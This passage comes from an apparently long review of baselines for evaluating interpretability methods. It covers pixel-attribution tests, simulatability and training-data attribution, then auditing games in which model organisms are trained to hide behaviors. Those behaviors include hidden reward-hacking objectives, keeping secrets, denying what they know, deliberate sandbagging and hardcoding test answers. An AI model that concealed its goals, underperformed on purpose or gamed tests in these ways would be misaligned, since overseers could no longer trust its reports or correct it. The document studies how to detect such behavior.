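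A method can also pass the test just by producing noisy maps, because the test rewards maps that change and random noise changes every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uncorrelated noise gets a nearly ideal result on SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which may partly explain why they did well. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than both the gradient and integrated gradients.

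They also object to randomizing layers from the output downward. If the untouched lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever happens in the layers above, and an accurate map should still show it as irrelevant. The maps from before and after randomization should therefore be somewhat similar.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomization and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. The result rules out maps that depend only on the image, such as an edge detector's output. It is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate, because random noise would also pass the test.

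### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls. But the network may lose accuracy simply because it has never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average color, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

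On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the original network had an accuracy of 76.7%. Removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop had therefore come from the unfamiliar appearance of the images rather than from lost information.

ROAR included a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector as controls that don't use the network. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after removing the top 90% of pixels and retraining. Lower accuracy means the ranking found more of the informative pixels.

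| Ranking | Uses the network | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | No | 65.9% |
| Gradient | Yes | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | Yes | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | Yes | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than both controls. Hooker and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe the methods as worse than random for every dataset and every share of pixels. When they removed only the top 10% of pixels in a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell to 58.5% with guided backpropagation and 60.1% with random removal, so guided backpropagation did slightly better than random.

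The basic methods failed partly because they ranked pixels with large negative attributions at the bottom, although those pixels may matter as much as the ones with large positive attributions. Squaring the attributions before ranking made all three methods slightly better than random.

The two successful methods make 15 noisy copies of an image and calculate the attributions for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions without squaring them, was no better than random.

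### Why blurring improves the result

The large gains for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may come partly from the shape of the area they remove. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a network can largely fill in scattered missing pixels from the ones around them, but it can't do this when a whole region is missing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

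Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how much the shape of the removed region matters on another dataset of bird photographs. They compared two controls that didn't use the network. One removed random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area. With half of each image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% for random pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%.

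They then blurred the maps from existing attribution methods. The blurring used neither the image nor the network, so by the data-processing inequality it couldn't add information about how the network makes decisions. It still improved the results in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such confounds.

A two-pixel example from their paper shows how a map can score better on ROAR while becoming useless as an explanation. Suppose the first pixel alone determines the correct label, and the original map marks the first or the second pixel depending on which network it explains. Removing the marked pixel only sometimes destroys the label information. If a processing step makes every map mark the first pixel, removal always destroys the label information and the ROAR score improves. But the map is now the same for every network,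 so it contains no information about any of them.

Scattered random pixels were therefore a weak baseline. This makes the basic methods' failure more damaging, because they lost to a ranking that the test puts at a disadvantage. It also makes VarGrad's success less impressive. A fairer control would be a random map as smooth as VarGrad's. The rectangle results come from a different dataset, so they don't show how much of its lead VarGrad would keep against such a map.

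Other results fit this explanation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and three other methods found important pixels, and smoothing the maps from one of these four made it perform as well as the best method.

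ROAR also evaluates newly trained networks, not the one that produced the attributions. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes it as more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. A map could score well by marking pixels that would help any network, even if the original network didn't use them.

### What should replace a missing pixel?

Fidelity metrics, the usual alternative, keep the original network and run it on altered images, even though these are unnatural. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the network's score falls. Insertion starts with an image made only of replacement values, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the score rises.

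In the manuscript *Back to the Baseline* (2024, posted publicly in December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods with 11 kinds of replacement for deleted pixels, including black, the average color, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' Deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favored method look better by choosing a replacement that suited it.

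The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the score is 3a + b, with pixel values a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the score by 0.3 for a and 0.9 for b, so b matters more. Adding 0.5 to a pixel raises the score by 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a matters more. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives the first ranking, and the plain gradient gives the second. Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. Each method correctly ranks the pixels for a different kind of change, and the choice of replacement determines which change the metric tests.

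Insertion rankings were much more stable, but they were stable because the score depended mainly on how the network handles images very unlike its training data. Such images contributed about 80% of the score on average. Picard and colleagues propose designing a replacement image for each network that produces almost no activation just before the output layer. This image removed information more effectively than existing replacements while staying closer to the training data. Using it should make comparisons between attribution methods more reliable. To know whether the methods beat results made without the network, researchers would still need to run an edge detector and a smooth random map through the same test.

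### Predicting a language model's answers

Researchers can test whether an explanation of a language model helps a person or program predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. The control is the same predictor working without the explanation. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of this kind, built from yes-or-no questions about 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor can't succeed just by knowing the right one.

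GPT-4 had to predict how likely a model was to answer "yes" to a new question. It saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with an explanation of each answer. The researchers tried four kinds of explanation:

- a similar question that the model had answered differently
- the model's own step-by-step reasons
- the 25 words or word pieces with the most attention in the model's final layer
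- the 25 with the largest integrated gradients

Only the last two use the model's internals. The table gives the average error for two models, measured as KL divergence, where lower is better. For scale, predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% gives an error of about 0.09.

| What GPT-4 saw | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
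| With differently answered questions | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| With the model's stated reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the topics, no kind of explanation reliably improved on the control. A simple text classifier trained on the model's earlier answers also came close, with errors of 0.11 and 0.09. Some explanations did help on individual topics. For sycophancy in Flan-Alpaca, adding questions that the model answered differently reduced the error from 0.19 to 0.15, but those explanations contain only the model's inputs and outputs.

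Mills and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation at all by replacing the language model with a simple formula and describing it to GPT-4. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague description and 0.16 with the exact weights. Ten human predictors also showed no clear overall benefit from explanations of the real models, although the models' stated reasons and the lists of important words helped them with hiring decisions.

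The result is a fair test of the explanations in the form GPT-4 received them, but that form put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. A list of important words doesn't show whether each word pushed the model toward "yes" or "no", which is the most useful information for predicting its answer. Gradient attribution did help an AI agent predict decisions in *Pando*, the study of models with hidden rules. The models in *ALMANACS* are also small and old by current standards. A stronger predictor might use the same explanations better or need them less.

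### Explanations that give away the answer

Simulatability tests are easy to pass if the predictor sees an explanation of the answer it has to predict. An explanation such as "The applicant should be hired because she has the most experience" states the answer, so the predictor can copy it without learning anything about how the model decides. *ALMANACS* avoids this leakage by showing its predictor, GPT-4, only explanations of answers to other questions, so GPT-4 has to generalize from them.

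Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability, a correction for tests that do show the explanation. An explanation counts as leaking if a predictor correctly guesses the model's answer from the explanation alone. They calculated how much the explanation improves accuracy over the question alone, separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations, and took the unweighted average of the two results.

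Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, adding the explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. For the other 20, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 points. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally, so it is (40 − 10)/2 = 15 points.

The correction reduces the reward for giving away the answer but doesn't eliminate it, because the leaking group still supplies half of the result. It may also underrate the nonleaking group. On a yes-or-no question, a nonleaking explanation is one that led the predictor to the wrong answer when read alone, so it will tend to mislead a predictor that also sees the question.

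### Influence methods and keyword search

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples behind an output. Many of these methods, known as influence methods, use gradients with respect to the model's weights. Let L(z) be the model's loss on a training example z and L(q) its loss on the output q that the researcher wants to explain. One small training step on z, with learning rate η, changes L(q) by approximately

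−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes q more likely. An influence method ranks the training examples by this similarity or a refinement of it.

The natural baseline is keyword search with BM25, a standard formula that ranks training documents by the words they share with the model's output. It weights words much as TF-IDF does and adjusts for document length. BM25 never uses the model itself, so two models trained on the same data would get the same ranking for the same output, even if they had learned to produce it from different examples.

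In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) compared attribution methods with BM25, a text-retrieval method that doesn't use the model. They tested how well each found the training examples that state a fact the model had produced. Methods based on gradients and methods based on the model's internal representations both had lower precision than BM25.

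This task favors keyword search because whether a passage states a fact depends only on the passage. For example, a passage stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw will probably contain "Curie", "born" and "Warsaw". But that passage may not have taught the model the fact. The model may have already learned it elsewhere, or guessed Warsaw from passages about other Polish scientists.

Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured both whether retrieved passages state a given fact and how much they influence the model's answer. They used an improved gradient method to search more than 160 billion tokens of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25, which doesn't use the model, was still better at finding passages that state the fact. To measure influence, they trained the model for one further step on each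 retrieved passage and checked how much more likely the correct answer became. The gradient method did best on that test.

The second test is more relevant to interpretability because it measures a property of the model. But it is close to what the gradient method calculates, since both concern the effect of a single training step, and it doesn't show what the model would have said if it had never been trained on the passage. The advantage doesn't extend to every use of training-data attribution. *DATE-LM*, a 2025 benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, covers selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were competitive with the model-based methods.

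## Do interpretability tools help auditors beyond what behavior shows?

Interpretability tools can help an auditor find a behavior that researchers have planted in a model, but better prompting has usually helped at least as much. The main exceptions are activation oracles on some secret-keeping models and gradient attribution on models with simple hidden rules. Three tools that read activations added nothing beyond what the transcript showed when the task was to explain behavior that nobody had planted.

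### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model organism to have a hidden behavior, and usually also trains it not to admit the behavior. An investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent, then tries to identify the behavior. The group knows the answer, so it can grade the investigator's guesses.

How much a tool helps depends heavily on what investigators can do without it. If they can only ask direct questions, and the model has learned to deflect them, almost any extra information will look useful. But a better prompt might have drawn out the same information. Zhong and colleagues describe this problem as the elicitation confounder.

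Marks and colleagues introduced these games in 2025 with a model that had a hidden reward-hacking objective: to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques in that game, so the teams' success doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. People also can't replay a game once they know the answer. Later studies have mostly used AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times from the same starting point.

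### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another answers as though the user is a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a simple encoding, but refuses to reveal what it says. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from the output of one technique.

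The white-box techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. Both helped the auditor more than simple baselines did, but the best techniques in all three settings were black-box. These used prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply or the user's next turn, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling the user's turn may work because the model learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

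The word game has another strong baseline that doesn't use the model's internals. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders beat direct prompting, but that a separate language model that read the hints and guessed the word was also effective. Recovering the word from activations is therefore weak evidence that a tool can find information missing from behavior, because the model's hints already reveal the word.

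Karvonen and colleagues then tested activation oracles on the same models. They gave each model a prompt that asked for its secret, collected its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle one direct question about them. The models' replies to these prompts didn't reveal the secrets. The oracle beat the best earlier white-box technique in all three settings, including 21% against 4% on the secret word and 59% against 52% on the encoded instruction. It also matched or beat the best black-box technique in two of the three.

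This is the strongest result for a white-box tool in these secret-keeping games, because the black-box techniques included prefilling, which had performed best before. The oracle also needed only one question, while the earlier techniques used pipelines that researchers had tuned for each task. However, its accuracy depended on which activations it read. Reading one well-chosen token instead of the whole sequence noticeably improved its score on the word game but lowered it elsewhere. An auditor who doesn't know the secret would have trouble choosing the best activations to read.

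### Better prompting in AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on fictional documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit its behavior, using one of two methods. The weaker method was supervised fine-tuning on replies with the admissions removed. The stronger method was KTO, which also penalizes the original admissions.

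The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write about 25,000 tokens before submitting its ten guesses, and it audited every model 16 times in each of 13 configurations. In one configuration it had only ordinary chat, and in each of the others it had chat and one other tool. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with chat alone.

Giving the agent prefilling or similar black-box techniques made almost no difference (34.5% to 35.0%). Success rose sharply when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the technique, ran them all on the target and returned the results. With this scaffolding, having the target continue raw text without chat formatting raised success to 58.0%, having it write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and prefilling raised it to 51.6%. These were the three best tools in the study.

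The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average change for the five white-box tools compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against admitting it | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 either way |
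| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The gain in the top row is an average over only 14 models, and one behavior could account for a good part of it. For the document-trained model that quietly opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Those 13 extra successes would by themselves raise the oracle's average over the 14 models by 5.8 points. But the oracle's advantage wasn't limited to this behavior, since it beat plain chat on 8 of the 14.

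For the same model, uplift also depends greatly on the comparison. The oracle's uplift over chat alone was 81 percentage points. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so an auditor who already had either would have gained nothing by switching to the oracle.

The scaffolded tools may have done better partly because they had better inputs. The agent could give the helper model a hint about what to look for, while the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all used activations from the same 50 general-purpose prompts. Running an oracle on the helper's prompts would be a fairer comparison.

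Better prompting also has limits. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a different kind of game, in which some models deliberately underperformed. Black-box methods failed in that game, and probes were more promising but could not reliably identify the underperforming models.

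### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools in AuditBench produced relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three likely causes.

Agents often don't use a tool well. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had raw-text completion without a helper, it never called the tool. When the agent could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

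A noisy tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Steering the target toward honesty often made it admit to misbehavior it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those false admissions. A black-box tool that supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor, had a similar effect. Agents with the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and their overall success rate was lower (30.9%).

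Finally, the agent may see the evidence but not draw the right conclusion. For example, one model hardcodes the answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and it missed the behavior.

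The gap means a lack of uplift doesn't prove a tool's output is uninformative. The gap may shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available. But it affects black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

### When a model won't explain itself

*Pando* separates the value of white-box tools from the value of asking the model. Each of its 720 models follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of the ten input fields. For example, a model might flag a request as a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions before predicting others.

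Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give only the decision, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason based on unrelated fields. The table shows how accurately the agent predicted new decisions.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
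| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for a reason worked better than any white-box tool. When they gave false reasons, asking lowered accuracy, and the best method was relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps how features inside the network influence one another) never did much better than the ten decisions alone.

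The agents with white-box tools didn't see the model's stated reasons. Comparing 81.8% with 79.4% therefore shows that true reasons were more useful than relevance patching, but not whether adding relevance patching to those reasons would have helped further. There was room for improvement, since each stated reason covers only one case and the agent saw only ten tokens of it.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were detecting. In 80 of the car-buying models, they used each tool's output to score every yes-or-no field, then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on whether the rule used that field. Whether the rule used a field explained an additional 56% of the variation for relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and no more than about 2% for the logit lens or sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. For example,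 they might be high for "color" whether or not color affected the decision.

This fits how gradients work, because they measure how changing an input affects the output, which is close to what an auditor wants to know about a decision rule. The other tools show what the model represents, but a model can represent a car's color without using it in its decisions.

Identifying the right fields didn't always lead to accurate predictions. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right fields (F1) from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised its prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points. To predict accurately, an agent also needs to know the rule's numerical thresholds and how its conditions combine. With four-field rules, every method's accuracy was between about 57% and 61%.

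The gain also depends on how many decisions the agent sees. With only three, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the models gave no reasons or false ones, and its lead narrowed as the agent saw more decisions. An auditor who can query a model thousands of times would gain less from relevance patching, at least on rules this simple.

### What the decision-tree vote adds

The last row of the table shows a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten known decisions. The vote uses no internals and no language model, yet it is a much stronger baseline than the agent with the same ten decisions. Without explanations, relevance patching leads the agent by 4.7 points but the vote by 2.6. With false explanations, it leads the agent by 3.7 points and the vote by 0.2, while plain gradients do slightly worse than the vote.

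The vote has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model wouldn't know the rule's form in advance. The vote matters mainly because it shows that the language-model agent missed patterns in the ten decisions. Gradient methods may provide some of their uplift by helping the agent notice those patterns.

Relevance patching is still clearly better than the vote at identifying which fields the rule uses, with an F1 of 78.4% against 68.0% when there are no explanations. It also predicts decisions better for rules with two or three fields, by 4 to 5 points. For one-field rules, which ten examples are nearly enough to determine, the vote predicts decisions slightly better.

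Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI research agent about 25 hours to improve on these methods. After 78 attempts, its best method combined relevance patching with candidate rules generated by a program and some checks on the result. It scored 82.7% on the car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. Most of the improvement came from better use of known signals, and the agent found no new kind of signal in the models' internals.

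### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Planted behaviors are convenient because researchers know the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE to get reliable answers for behavior that arises on its own. The system, described in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, finds odd behavior in a model's ordinary responses and tests what causes it.

CHIVE starts by sampling 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model looks for unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B described a function randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b",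 the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names evidently caused the mistake. Removing the surrounding code made little difference.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard claims in between, so chance variation in the 30 responses determines few labels. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought those edits were worth testing. Further filters remove edits that changed several things at once, effects that didn't reproduce, and behaviors without a clear cause. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained.

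A predictor agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers didn't allow tools that change the prompt or the activations, because a predictor could use them to reproduce the experiment instead of predicting its result. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors on Gemma.

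| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also gave no uplift on Qwen3-8B, on a version of it that reasons before answering, or on the unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims. For Opus, the uplift stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 when the number of tool calls or tokens per call changed. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to optimize the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

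These checks make it unlikely that poor use of the tools explains the whole result. Some claims may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the best achievable score is unknown. But the transcript-only score was well below 1.0, and it fell to 0.78 on the reasoning model when the researchers kept only claims the predictor had been unsure about. The tools didn't raise the score on those claims either, so easy questions alone don't explain the tie.

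### Why the descriptions didn't help

The predictors did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly toward "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Overall, its accuracy fell by about two points.

The NLA descriptions rarely said that the part of the prompt in question caused the behavior, which is what the predictor needed to know. They usually mentioned both, but both were already visible in the transcript. A judge looked for a statement of this causal link in the descriptions for 479 true claims and found one for three claims (0.6%). When the judge read the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, it found one for 1.2% of claims.

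Weaker clues were more common. A judge who didn't know the answers found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The clues alone predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUROC by 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already in the transcripts.

Individual cases show how the NLA descriptions could help or mislead the predictor. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor estimated how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if told that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. In another case, the user hadn't named a streamer, but Gemma looked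 up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to detect because they put something into the activations that isn't in the prompt. An auditor can look for concepts that are active for no visible reason, such as "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it. With natural behavior, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part mattered. This would explain why the same kinds of tools helped auditors in auditing games, including the one for NLAs described at the start of this report.

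### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

The tools might have failed because they lose information that the model itself could use. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of CHIVE experiments. They trained each model on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other model. A model with usable private information should predict its own behavior better than an outsider trained on the same data, but neither model did. The trained models predicted nearly as well as Opus reading the same transcripts, which suggests that they had learned general patterns in how models behave.

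*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion on different tasks. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate "observer" role, partly using experiments generated with CHIVE. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five new tests, such as detecting sycophancy and cheating on programming tasks. A more capable outside model reading the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

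The paper takes the gap between the observer and these larger models as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the target's weights. The observer may benefit, but the two larger models also did much worse than the outside model that had no such training. The training may have suited them badly, in which case the gap exaggerates the value of shared weights. When all the methods reasoned before answering, the observer only roughly matched the best transcript reader. The activation oracle's result is easier to interpret because it trailed a transcript reader here, as it did in CHIVE.

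### Where internals should matter most

In a post about the CHIVE results, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author calls the evaluation a fair test on which interpretability tools could plausibly have helped, and treats their failure to help as evidence against their usefulness. The co-author also argues that interpretability has more to offer elsewhere. CHIVE gets its answers by editing prompts, so it only includes questions that can be settled that way.

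The author gives two examples of questions that are much harder to settle this way. The first is whether a model avoided causing serious harm in a test because it recognized the test, without saying so. The obvious experiment is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is hard to create a convincing situation in which a model could, for example, kill someone. The second is whether a model knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. A transcript reader can't detect those flaws, but the model's internals might show that it knows about them.

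These are good reasons not to judge interpretability tools by CHIVE alone, but they are not evidence that the tools work in harder cases, where nobody can easily check their output. Karvonen and colleagues treat CHIVE as a stand-in for questions without known answers, and consider failure on it a bad sign for those questions. Claims about what a model believed also tend to imply a prediction about its behavior. For example, saying that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring mainly because it suggests that the model would have stopped without that belief.

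Another defense is that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. The paper tests this on four cases in which researchers had used NLAs to explain a model's odd behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Given only a description of each behavior, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 listed the researchers' explanation among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually more. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the explanations, which could have affected their wording. Still, a language model's guesses are an obvious baseline for any tool that suggests hypotheses.

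### Do results on model organisms carry over?

Most evidence that tools help auditors comes from models with planted behaviors, so it matters whether those models resemble ordinary ones. To test this, Szablewski and colleagues planted one of three behaviors in models with about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven different training methods for each behavior and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

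The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed from one behavior to another. Retraining with the data in a different order made much less difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation. Models were often among the hardest to read when the researchers built the behavior into one stage of normal training instead of adding it afterward. Building it in is probably closer to how an unwanted behavior would arise in practice.

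The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model learns the behavior from the answers of a model that already has it. Activation oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the distilled ones. When the original model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate for models distilled from it was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that standard training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and that distilled models lack these traces because they learn from ordinary-looking answers.

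Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data, a common precaution to keep the secret from standing out in the activations, turned out to be unreliable. Cywiński and colleagues used it, as did Karvonen and colleagues in their oracle study. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models trained with and without mixing. Mixing made the behavior substantially harder for an activation oracle to find in two pairs, easier in two and about the same in four. They used equal amounts of both kinds of data, whereas Cywiński and colleagues used ten times as much unrelated data, so heavier mixing might work better.

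The best results also generally required comparing the model's activations with those of the original model, and an outside auditor may not have a suitable original. The study is limited because its models are very small and their behaviors harmless. It measures how easily tools can read different models, but not whether the tools work better than determined questioning of the models.

Training can also make a model harder to interpret by damaging it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models trained to give only a decision. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, they scored 85.7% as high as the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from that model's. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Asking the models directly may therefore have worked badly in this part of *Pando* partly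 because they had lost some of their ability to converse.

The damage may also have affected a white-box tool, the logit lens. When Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with a less harmful method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, where the logit lens worked better on models with higher general-knowledge scores (rank correlation 0.76). These are correlations, and of the nine tools they tried on *Pando*, they report this link only for the logit lens.

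A model organism can make a tool look better than it is by leaving unusual traces in the activations, or make it look worse by blurring what the model would normally represent. This complicates Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools that struggle in *Pando*'s simple, favorable setting are unlikely to manage harder audits, because the setting may not have been so favorable for the logit lens. This objection doesn't apply to CHIVE's negative result, because its target models had no planted behavior.

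## Which baselines should an interpretability paper report?

The baselines a paper needs depend on what it claims. Shuffled labels are a good control for the claim that activations contain some information, but not for the claim that a tool helps auditors. Researchers have proposed several sets of controls since 2025. The most detailed proposals focus on null controls, which don't show whether someone could have got the same result by reading the text.

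### What researchers have proposed

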